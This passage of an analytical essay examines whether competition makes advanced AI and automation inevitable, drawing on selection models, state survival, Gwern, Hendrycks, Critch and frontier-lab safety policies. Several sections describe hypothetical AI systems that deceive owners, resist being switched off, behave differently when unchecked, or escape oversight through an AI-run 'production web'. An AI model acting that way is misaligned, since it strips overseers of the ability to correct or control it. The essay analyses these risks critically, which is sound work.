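
- Variation: the actors differ in some trait, such as how much they spend on safety.
- Transmission: later actors tend to resemble earlier ones, through inheritance, copying or imitation.
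- Differential success: actors with the trait survive or grow at a different rate because they have it.
- Time: these differences last long enough to change the population before conditions change.

A simple equation shows how the fourth condition depends on the third. Let p be the share of the population that has the trait, and let s be the difference in growth rates, so that s is 0.02 if actors with the trait grow by 5% a year and the others by 3%. The share then changes at the rate

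dp/dt = s·p(1 − p).

The trait spreads slowly when few actors have it, and again when few actors without it are left to replace. If s is 2%, the share rises by about 0.02 percentage points a year when it is 1%, and by 0.5 percentage points a year when it is 50%.

The length of the whole process is easier to calculate from the odds, p/(1 − p), whose natural logarithm rises by exactly s each year. As p rises from 1% to 99%, the odds rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the process takes about 9.2/s years.

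| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 920 | 1,840 |
| 2% | 230 | 460 |
| 10% | 46 | 92 |
| 50% | 9 | 18 |

Selection runs in the same direction in all four rows, but only in the last would a government planning for the next 20 years need to treat the outcome as imminent. A writer who shows that ruthless firms have an advantage has shown that s is positive, but whether those firms will take over in any period that matters depends on how large s is. If the advantage is 2% a year and lasts 50 years before the market changes, the ruthless firms will grow from 1% of the total to less than 3%.

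Selection has not yet adapted human fertility to modern conditions. Bostrom (2009) noted that birth rates have fallen dramatically in rich countries, and that people's current preferences about having children do not maximise their number of descendants. A stronger desire for children would presumably spread if conditions stayed the same, but biological evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour, and contraception, housing costs and women's careers have changed those conditions within two or three.

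The size of s also determines how much intervention is needed to reverse selection. Suppose that skipping safety tests lets a company grow two percentage points faster each year. A fine that slows its growth by three points makes s negative, and companies that skip tests become rarer. This works even if companies are no more virtuous than before, as long as someone catches the offenders. The claim that ruthless companies will take over therefore holds only if nobody changes the rewards.

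### Do firms and states evolve?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested claims of this kind in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. The essay responds to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought selection pressure was bound to exist wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there would be, and used an equation by the geneticist George Price to answer:

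change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Covariance measures how strongly two things vary together. It is small if actors with more of a characteristic leave only slightly more successors, or if all the actors are nearly alike. For a characteristic that an actor either has or lacks, Price's equation roughly reduces to the growth equation above.

Companies compete, and incompetent ones go bankrupt, but the survivors pass on their characteristics poorly. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot work at both the parent company and its offshoot. If a company no longer resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases. A gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and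 still be there for another gene to build on. Yudkowsky concluded that human designers create the complex features of companies, and that bankruptcy adds only a little further selection.

That is a strong objection to the idea that competition will evolve elaborately ruthless companies that nobody designed, but a weaker one to the claim that competition will make an existing trait more common. A commenter on the essay gave the example of self-replicating nanobots with a circuit that stops them from multiplying. If a mutation disables the circuit in one nanobot, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Skipping safety tests is also a simple trait, and a company can copy it from a rival without being descended from that rival.

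The argument also seems to fit states poorly. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines the death of a state as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 this happened once every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so about 0.5% of them died each year. If states without some useful trait had died at that rate and states with it had never died, the trait would have taken about 1,800 years to spread from 1% of states to 99%. This calculation counts states, but a conqueror also gains land and people, so selection measured by territory could have been faster. Even so, few political arrangements have lasted long enough for the death of states alone to explain how common they are.

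The states that died were not reliably the weak ones either. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. States caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. For example, Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland between 1772 and 1795. Other states cannot copy or avoid a position between great powers as they could a practice, so deaths of this kind do little to spread successful practices. Lemke's *How States Die*, which used a much broader definition of a state, also found that strength was unrelated to death, and that victory in war was not associated with longer survival.

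Since 1945 violent state death has almost ceased. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but Iraq failed to keep Kuwait after invading it in 1990. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back. Fazal's *State Death* attributes much of the decline in violent deaths to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted, and Fazal has also cited nuclear weapons and growing trade. With little danger of conquest, badly run states could last. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on extracting the country's wealth because he did not need a strong army to defend its borders.

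Governments thus greatly weakened one of the selection pressures on themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves no choice. They could also let that pressure return. Russia's attempt to take over Ukraine in 2022 directly challenged the norm against conquest, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling. Even if conquest became as common as it was before 1945, though, it would still remove states slowly.

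### Competition without replacement

Competition can also change states that survive, because their leaders anticipate the danger. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined whether countries adopt technology faster when the world is more competitive. They followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008. Their main analysis used 82,567 observations, each recording the change in one country's per-person use of one technology in one year.

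To measure competition, they calculated how concentrated power was in a few states, using each state's share of the world's people, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. They counted the world as more competitive when power was spread more evenly, and showed that disputes and wars were more common in more competitive periods.

Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, the average adoption rate rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, an increase of about 31%. Over 20 years, a technology would become about 2.3 times as common at the lower rate and about three times at the higher rate. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption. The link was about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against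 a foreign threat.

The evidence is fairly good, but the thousands of observations come from a single international system over 188 years, and concentration is the same for every country in any given year. Other worldwide changes at the same times could therefore explain part of the pattern, although the result held after controlling for war, democracy and military spending. Adoption also continued at a substantial rate when competition was weak, so competition may explain some of the speed of adoption but not why it happens at all.

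Milner and Solstad use Swedish railways to show how the effect might work. Sweden's parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, with some opponents warning that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and made Europe look much more dangerous. Parliament soon backed large public investments, and the future finance minister Johan August Gripenstedt compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

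Swedish politicians saw a threat and changed their policy, much as governments do in the race argument. No railway-building power conquered and replaced Sweden. The study is therefore good evidence that competitive pressure speeds up technology, but not that selection removes states that resist. This matters because leaders who respond to a threat may respond differently if an agreement reduces it.

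### Large scales and long periods

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed "military–economic adaptationism" as a way to reconcile selection with choice. On this view, economic and military competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last. The limits are clearest over large areas and long periods. At smaller scales, Dafoe argued, historians can be right to emphasise accident, politics and culture. Technological determinism and its critics may therefore both be correct, but about different scales.

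Japan illustrates how long selection can take. From the 1630s its rulers severely restricted foreign trade and contact, and they kept this up for over two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access, and within a few decades Japan had adopted railways, factories and a modern army. Military competition arguably ended the policy, but only after generations of people had lived their whole lives under it.

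There may be more room for choice than Japan's eventual change of course suggests. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume. The essay acknowledges that these cases may be a poor guide to the modern era. Premodern societies often had little contact with one another, so a less productive technology could survive where no competitor was near enough to displace it.

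The growth equation roughly quantifies Dafoe's distinction. With an advantage of 2% a year, contingency can affect the outcome for centuries, but with one of 50% it can do so for less than 20 years. Most arguments in AI strategy concern the next decade or two, so a tendency visible only across centuries gives them little support. These arguments need evidence that selection on AI will be unusually strong.

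### Whether AI systems fit better

In several ways, AI systems meet the conditions better than firms or states. A developer with enough hardware can make any number of exact copies of a model, whereas a company cannot copy its founder. Hendrycks adds that transmission does not require copying, because developers building a new system from scratch reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before.

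Software can also lose its users quickly. Microsoft's monopoly gave Internet Explorer a large advantage, but people left it for faster and safer browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft released the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and now offers a browser built on the same base as Chrome. Hendrycks uses this history, which took a few decades, as an example of evolution outside biology. AI agents that revise and copy themselves without human help could go through generations far faster.

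However, exact copying weakens the argument because it removes variation. Yudkowsky noted that nanodevices would hardly evolve if they all carried the same instructions, encrypted so that any error would scramble the whole set. Similarly, a million copies of one AI model are only one variant. Variation comes from developers who train different models and customers who adapt them to their own purposes.

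Hendrycks expects some of that variety to be dangerous. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one might tell its agent not to get caught. Hendrycks argues that the second agent will generally do better because it has more options. But its growth advantage is what it gains by breaking the law minus what it loses in fines, lawsuits and customers. If courts make companies pay for what their agents do, an agent willing to break the law could be a worse product.

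Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of humans, whether or not the system intends it. An AI system that puts a person out of work often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, extends the term to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Competition plausibly favours selfishness in this broad sense, since useful machines do displace workers. But it does not follow that competition favours systems that deceive their owners or resist being switched off, and the prediction of catastrophe depends mainly on those.

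The historical evidence in the 2023 paper has a similar gap. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand. Over about 25 years, developers gave up transparency for performance. It is less clear that they would also give up honesty, because customers have a strong reason to care whether a program lies, even if they may not care how it works.

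The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docility. They argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines if the people choosing want obedient ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

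Hendrycks has a partial answer, because breeders can only select for what they can observe. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, so a system can do well by telling people what they want to hear. An agent built into a company's daily operations is also less likely to be switched off than one that is easy to remove, whatever its owners intended. Domestication should therefore work best for traits that show up in testing, and much less well on systems that behave differently when nobody is checking.

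Hendrycks does not claim that any of this is unavoidable. The paper allows that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competition that selection depends on, and it proposes better-designed motives for AI agents, limits on what they can do, and institutions that reward cooperation. If selection is strong, it would be important to take such measures early. At an advantage of 50% a year, a kind of agent would grow from 1% of the total to half in about nine years. Regulators who waited that long would have to restrict something that much of the economy already relied on.

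## The market argument: whatever pays will be built

The market argument is that if one kind of AI system is more useful than the alternatives, someone will pay for it, so someone will build it. An economy could come to rely on autonomous AI agents just because customers preferred them, even if no developer feared a rival and no careful company went bankrupt.

### Tools and agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI would be much safer as a "tool" than as an agent. A tool works out which action would score best and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent takes the action itself.

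The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. One reason is that a human who approves each step slows everything down. If the human accounts for half the time a trading program needs to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In general, if the human takes up a share h of the time and the machine's part becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes

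1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times as fast. Suppose the human takes up 10% of the time. Removing her would speed the process up by only 11%, so the company may as well keep her. Once the machine's part is ten times as fast, she takes up more than half of the time that remains, and removing her would more than double the speed. The better the machine gets, the more it costs to keep a human in charge of it.

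The person working with the AI may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their program could exploit a mistake by the opposing human, sometimes just a misclick.

Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict moves in human games, and it went from professional to superhuman strength only after playing against itself. An agent can also give advice when acting would not help, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

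The commercial prediction has held up well in software. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, answered questions. By 2026 the leading developers also sold agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files, run programs and fix their own errors with little supervision. Programming is an easy case for the argument, though, because a test can often catch an agent's mistake before it does harm. The evidence fits the prediction about intelligence less well. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, which is closer to how Gwern expected tools to learn, and developers then turned them into agents.

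Gwern argued that market pressure favors Agent AIs if nobody resists it, but did not call their adoption inevitable. Gwern wrote that law, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing at once, "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs".

### Losing influence without a takeover

If AI agents replace people in most jobs, humanity may lose control of its institutions as well as its wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that loss of control could happen without any AI system seizing power.

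The argument starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People have influence because they can vote and take their business elsewhere, but also because little would get done without them.

AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. An insurer that keeps human claims staff pays more and answers more slowly than an automated rival, so it automates or loses customers. A government that insists on human officials and a human army faces similar pressure from other states. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but together they leave institutions with less reason to consider what people want.

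The losses also reinforce one another. If a government gets most of its revenue from automated companies, it can listen to those companies more than to voters, and may write laws that speed up automation. AI-generated films, news and companionship could make people more comfortable with handing over decisions to AI. People might eventually be unable to regain control, even though nobody had intended to take it from them.

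The early stages may be hard to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that humans will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If these teams outperform people working alone, even though their work poorly reflects their members' values, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

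The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may vanish but denies that all humans would lose power. Unless AI systems can own property, all the income from the machines goes to their human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. Humans would still decide which films and news sold, because they would have the money. The critique also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could be disempowered if their AI systems told them the truth, since they would have warning, a strong motive to stop and few parties to negotiate with. It estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

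This objection is strong against the claim that everyone loses influence but weak against the claim that most people do, because someone with no savings gains nothing from machines having human owners. The critique accepts this and treats concentrated power as the more plausible result. It also sketches a scenario in which even the owners lose out. There are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, and people get ahead by handing more control to slightly misaligned systems, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so.

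Kulveit and colleagues thought intervention was still possible, so their claim is conditional too. It also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in general, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### The production web

The researcher Andrew Critch had told a similar story in March 2021. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several ways humanity could die out without any single person or machine being the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. For example, if one company leaves a competitive industry, another does its work.

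In one of Critch's stories, companies hand their management to AI. The more automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another, and eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from human-run businesses. By the time people agree that the web is working against their interests, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. It gradually uses up things humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

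Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in reply why the shareholders fare so badly. He argued that if each company's AI serves its owners, it should warn them of the danger and spend money on keeping them alive. A system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board wants is misaligned. Christiano therefore thought the story depended on a failure to align individual systems, and that work on alignment was the best way to prevent that outcome.

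Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back, as other boards are doing. Every board would prefer that they all stop cutting meetings, but none can arrange it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Critch thought that research on bargaining between companies and between states would do more to solve it than further research on alignment.

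Christiano also doubted that the pressure was strong enough. Suppose one group reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is only about a third. Either way, people could live comfortably without falling far behind their competitors. Critch agreed that the disadvantage is small in the long run but thought ruthless companies could gain a large advantage early on, while control of the new economy was still undecided.

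The disagreement depends largely on how much work it takes to supervise a fast system. If a small team can check a company's AI in a few days, boards have little reason to skip the checks, and a law requiring them would be a small burden. If proper checks take months, each board is under much more pressure to skip them. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that the United States and its allies, together with China, produce a large part of the world's output and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. They could impose slow checks and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that rival cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, but also thought that a bargain could prevent it.

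### Does technology follow a fixed order?

Barnett and colleagues' essay for Mechanize includes no such condition. Its three factual premises are that people discover a "tech tree" of possible inventions rather than design it, that humanity does not control its path through the tree, and that full automation lies at the end of that path.

The first premise is partly obvious, since nobody could have built a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But Barnett and colleagues claim much more. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in the same order and in the same way, whatever anyone chooses.

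Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

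A list of coincidences cannot show how common they are. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, collects better measures. A 1966 survey of scientists implied that rivals beat researchers to about 2.5% of their projects. In structural biology, where teams register protein models before publication, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. Among successful US patent applications, only about 0.02% involved simultaneous invention, even if every official dispute over who invented something first is counted as a case of it.

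These rates give a rough idea of what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 3% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. With a 2% yearly chance, it is 67%. The yearly chance may be higher for important discoveries, because researchers crowd into work that they expect to matter. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. With a 10% yearly chance, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12%. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the broad structure of human knowledge is probably robust, but the finer details are not.

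That conclusion supports the main point made by Barnett and colleagues, because a machine able to do any job would obviously be valuable, and if one laboratory gave up, others would continue. It does not support their claim that the order and form of technologies are fixed, since those are details. The famous pairs of inventors also drew on the same published science. When war cut scientists off from one another after 1914, the topics studied on the two sides drifted apart. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely explored. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems.

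If Bell had given up, the world would still have had Gray's telephone. But nobody was trying to stop both of them, so the case doesn't show what governments could have done together.

Barnett and colleagues' other evidence comes from isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency, monarchs and tax officials. Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individual people, answers their essay premise by premise in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows. The ancient Greeks also built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century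 BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

How much the Aztecs resembled the Spanish depends on how broadly one describes them. Both had cities and bureaucracies, but only the Spanish had iron tools and ocean-going ships. If one society can work iron thousands of years before another, the convergence is too loose to support a forecast about the next few decades of AI. Such gaps are probably much shorter in a connected world, where people can copy inventions from other societies.

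Ilija Lichkovski, who writes for a student AI safety group, went further and argued that small events make technological paths diverge. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. Movable type appeared in China centuries before Gutenberg but changed much less there, partly because Chinese printers needed thousands of characters. The Petrov case is a poor comparison for an invention, because a single nuclear war would change history, whereas people can keep trying to build a useful machine after repeated failures. Movable type is better evidence, since it shows that the same invention can arrive centuries apart in different places and have very different effects.

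### Can people refuse a useful technology?

Barnett and colleagues discuss two obvious counterexamples to the second premise, nuclear power and human cloning. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, but they gave up little because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, but a clone takes decades to grow up, so a country that refuses to clone people loses little by waiting. Barnett and colleagues therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

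Both explanations are reasonable, but they narrow the essay's claim from technology in general to a small class of cases. Drago objects that nothing could count against the narrower claim, because whether a technology was decisive is judged by whether people adopted it. The objection would fail if Barnett and colleagues could say in advance which technologies qualify. They do offer something like a test, under which a technology qualifies if no alternative works about as well for nearly the same price. Full automation might well pass, but governments have seriously tried to stop so few technologies that pass that history provides little evidence about the odds of stopping it.

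Their remaining examples are about the spread of things that already existed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. These cases show that it is hard to contain a technology once others can copy it. They are weaker evidence about whether people can choose not to develop one, especially one that needs huge data centres. Even controls on copying have sometimes lasted. China kept silk production from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners would have profited enormously from learning it.

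The energy example may even count against their argument. As Drago observes, fossil fuels once had no good substitute. By their test, people should therefore have been unable to choose anything else. But governments subsidised wind and solar power for decades before either could compete, and the subsidies helped make them cheap. People can sometimes create the substitute they need in order to give up a technology.

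Jan Kulveit also rejected the premise, although *Gradual Disempowerment*, on which he is lead author, predicts that competition will push people out of their roles. Kulveit argued that the essay treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. Humanity coordinates badly now but could improve, and a civilisation that could act on its intentions would be able to choose which technologies to develop. On this view, the outcome depends on whether people build better means of coordination before they make human labour worthless. Kulveit gave no evidence that they will, but the essay's conclusion holds only if they certainly won't, and its history of inventions doesn't show that.

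### Is full automation the end point?

To support the third premise, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms. A factory can build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without people. They expect the same to hold for almost every job, and they expect any country that refuses to automate to fall far behind.

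This is Gwern's argument about human delay applied to the whole economy, and it is the strongest part of the essay. It shows that automation would be profitable wherever a machine can do the whole job and the customer cares only about the result. But some customers care who does the work. Parents may want a human to look after their children even if a robot is cheaper, and defendants may want a human judge. The law can also require a human, as when only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug. Competition could reduce these exceptions, but the difference between automating almost all jobs and all jobs matters to the people who hold the remaining ones.

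Drago argues that AI designed to assist people could also stay competitive for a long time. Workers threatened by automation would be eager to pay for tools that kept them employed, and a large market would give developers more feedback and lower costs, as happened with solar panels. Workers would have to buy the tools before losing their incomes, because they could not afford them afterwards. The argument plausibly explains how assistance could get cheaper, but automation would also get cheaper with scale. Drago concedes that the approach may not work. Both sides also have commercial interests. Drago's company builds assistants, and Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

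### Preventing, delaying and steering

Bostrom defended a more careful version of the tech tree. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture gives no date, and because it concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, it leaves open how people obtain them and in what order. Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. Someone could accept the conjecture and still reject the claim that humanity will develop the same things in the same order whatever it chooses.

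Prevention, delay and steering are therefore separate goals.

Prevention avoids all the harm from a technology but also gives up all its benefits, and it has to work every year. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Even a ban that eventually collapses may have delayed the technology for a long time.

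The value of delaying advanced AI depends on how much safer people make it in the meantime. Suppose that waiting five years would reduce the chance that advanced AI kills everyone from 10% to 8%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 160 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years, and earlier AI might have saved some of them. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses unless earlier AI would have prevented more than 53% of those deaths. If the delay reduces the risk by only half a percentage point, that threshold falls to 13%. These calculations leave out future generations and every benefit except survival.

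*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", also weighs both sides. It accepts that delaying self-driving cars leads to deaths, but argues that moving faster leaves society less time to prepare. It draws a comparison with the end of the British Empire, which it regards as unavoidable. Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

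Steering changes the form of a technology or the order in which related technologies arrive. It may not require anyone to give anything up. Suppose that AI makes it easy to design dangerous viruses, that a good defence takes three years longer to develop, and that each unprotected year carries a 2% risk of a catastrophic outbreak. The total risk over those three years is about 6%. If governments pay to have the defence ready first, that risk largely disappears, even though the dangerous capability arrives just as soon. Steering is usually the easiest of the three to reconcile with competition, because companies can make money from vaccines and security software. It is much harder when the safer form earns less than the dangerous one, as Gwern worries is the case with AI tools and agents.

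### Safety commitments under competition

A policy change at OpenAI suggests how competition affects unprofitable restraint. In April 2025 the company revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for and guards against severe risks from its models. The new version allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

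The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's behaviour to affect what it could justify, and wrote that expectation into its rules. It does not show that the company has weakened any safeguard. OpenAI must still be more careful than the rival, which limits how far its standards can fall in one step. But if several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful among them.

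Anthropic went further in February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safety measures in place. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to do this alone, and it separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A company founded to take safety seriously was now making step 4 of the standard argument, that unilateral restraint changes only who gets there first.

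Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition, saying that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure and that governments had been slow to act. The revision is still the clearer of the two pieces of evidence, because it removed a burdensome promise and cited rivals as a reason. Both companies say they could show restraint if others did, but a player in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say that.

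## From "it will happen" to "we should do it"

Step 6 of the standard argument, "so we should pursue it", does not follow from steps 1 to 5 without a further premise. A doctor who learns that a flu epidemic will reach her town next month might order vaccine, ask the mayor to cancel the fair or leave town. She would not conclude that she should help spread the flu. What she should do depends on her values and on what difference each option would make, and she cannot learn either from the forecast alone.

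Three premises commonly fill this gap in arguments about competition:

- Our taking part improves the result, for instance because we would build the thing more carefully than others.
- Resistance costs more than it gains.
- Nobody is to blame for what they cannot prevent.

Either of the first two premises can justify taking part if the facts support it, but the premise about blame cannot, because it is at most a reply to an accusation. A passer-by who cannot stop a crowd from looting a shop is not to blame for the looting, but that gives him no reason to join in.

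### The idle argument

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that if an outcome is certain, there is no point in doing anything. This is the fatalist's argument that a sick man need not call a doctor, because fate has already settled whether he will recover. Ancient philosophers called it the idle argument. In *de Fato* (On Fate, 44 BC), Cicero noted that the argument works just as well without the word "fate", as long as "you will recover" has always been either true or false. He thought that anyone who accepted the argument would do nothing for the rest of their life.

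The Stoic Chrysippus replied by distinguishing between simple and compound facts about the future. "Socrates will die on this day" might be simple, meaning that he dies then whatever he does. "Laius will father Oedipus" is compound, because it cannot come true unless Laius sleeps with a woman. Chrysippus called such facts "confatal", meaning that the action and its result are fated together. Recovering by calling a doctor is also confatal.

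The mistake in the idle argument is in the words "whether or not". A prediction that the patient will recover may be true because of what he will do, so its truth does not show that he would recover if he did something else. Similarly, "machines will do most jobs by 2050" might be true only because engineers will build the machines and legislators will allow them. It would not follow that the machines would arrive even if the engineers and legislators chose differently.

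Carneades, another ancient philosopher, thought Chrysippus's answer was incomplete. If earlier causes fix everything, they also fix whether the patient calls the doctor, and then nothing is in the patient's power. This is a fair objection to Stoic fate. A government deciding whether to support a treaty needs to know whether the outcome depends on its decision, and it can work that out without settling the question of free will.

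### George and the keener chemist

People who cite competition as a reason to take part often use the replaceability argument, and rarely think that all action is pointless. The argument is that an act does little or no harm if someone else would do it anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* gives the example of Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, who said in 2002 that closing Britain's defence industry would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

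The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without George, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would probably push it along faster. He wants George to take the job partly because this rival's zeal alarms him.

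Utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, seems to imply that George should obviously accept. Williams disagreed. Under utilitarianism, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so what George must do with his life depends on the keener chemist's plans. Williams argued that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that it is absurd to expect George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which choice would produce the most happiness.

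Williams did not think that this responsibility always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one. Williams suspected that the utilitarian was right that Jim should kill the captive. But if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Governments in an arms race use it too. A rival's programme changes the consequences of each option, but the government still chooses among them.

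Sometimes a worse replacement is a real prospect. In *The moral problem of worse actors*, Wisor (2014) discusses Talisman, a Canadian oil company that was a partner in a Sudanese venture while Sudan's government was using oil revenue to fight a civil war. Under pressure from campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to an Indian state company that cared less about human rights criticism, and Canada lost some of its influence over Sudan. Wisor concluded that it can be permissible, and occasionally obligatory, to do something bad in order to keep out someone worse. But people who do so should still say openly that the activity is bad, work for rules that would end it, and compensate those it harms. By this standard, George's justification would be hard to believe if he kept accepting promotions and bonuses.

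### Does it really make no difference?

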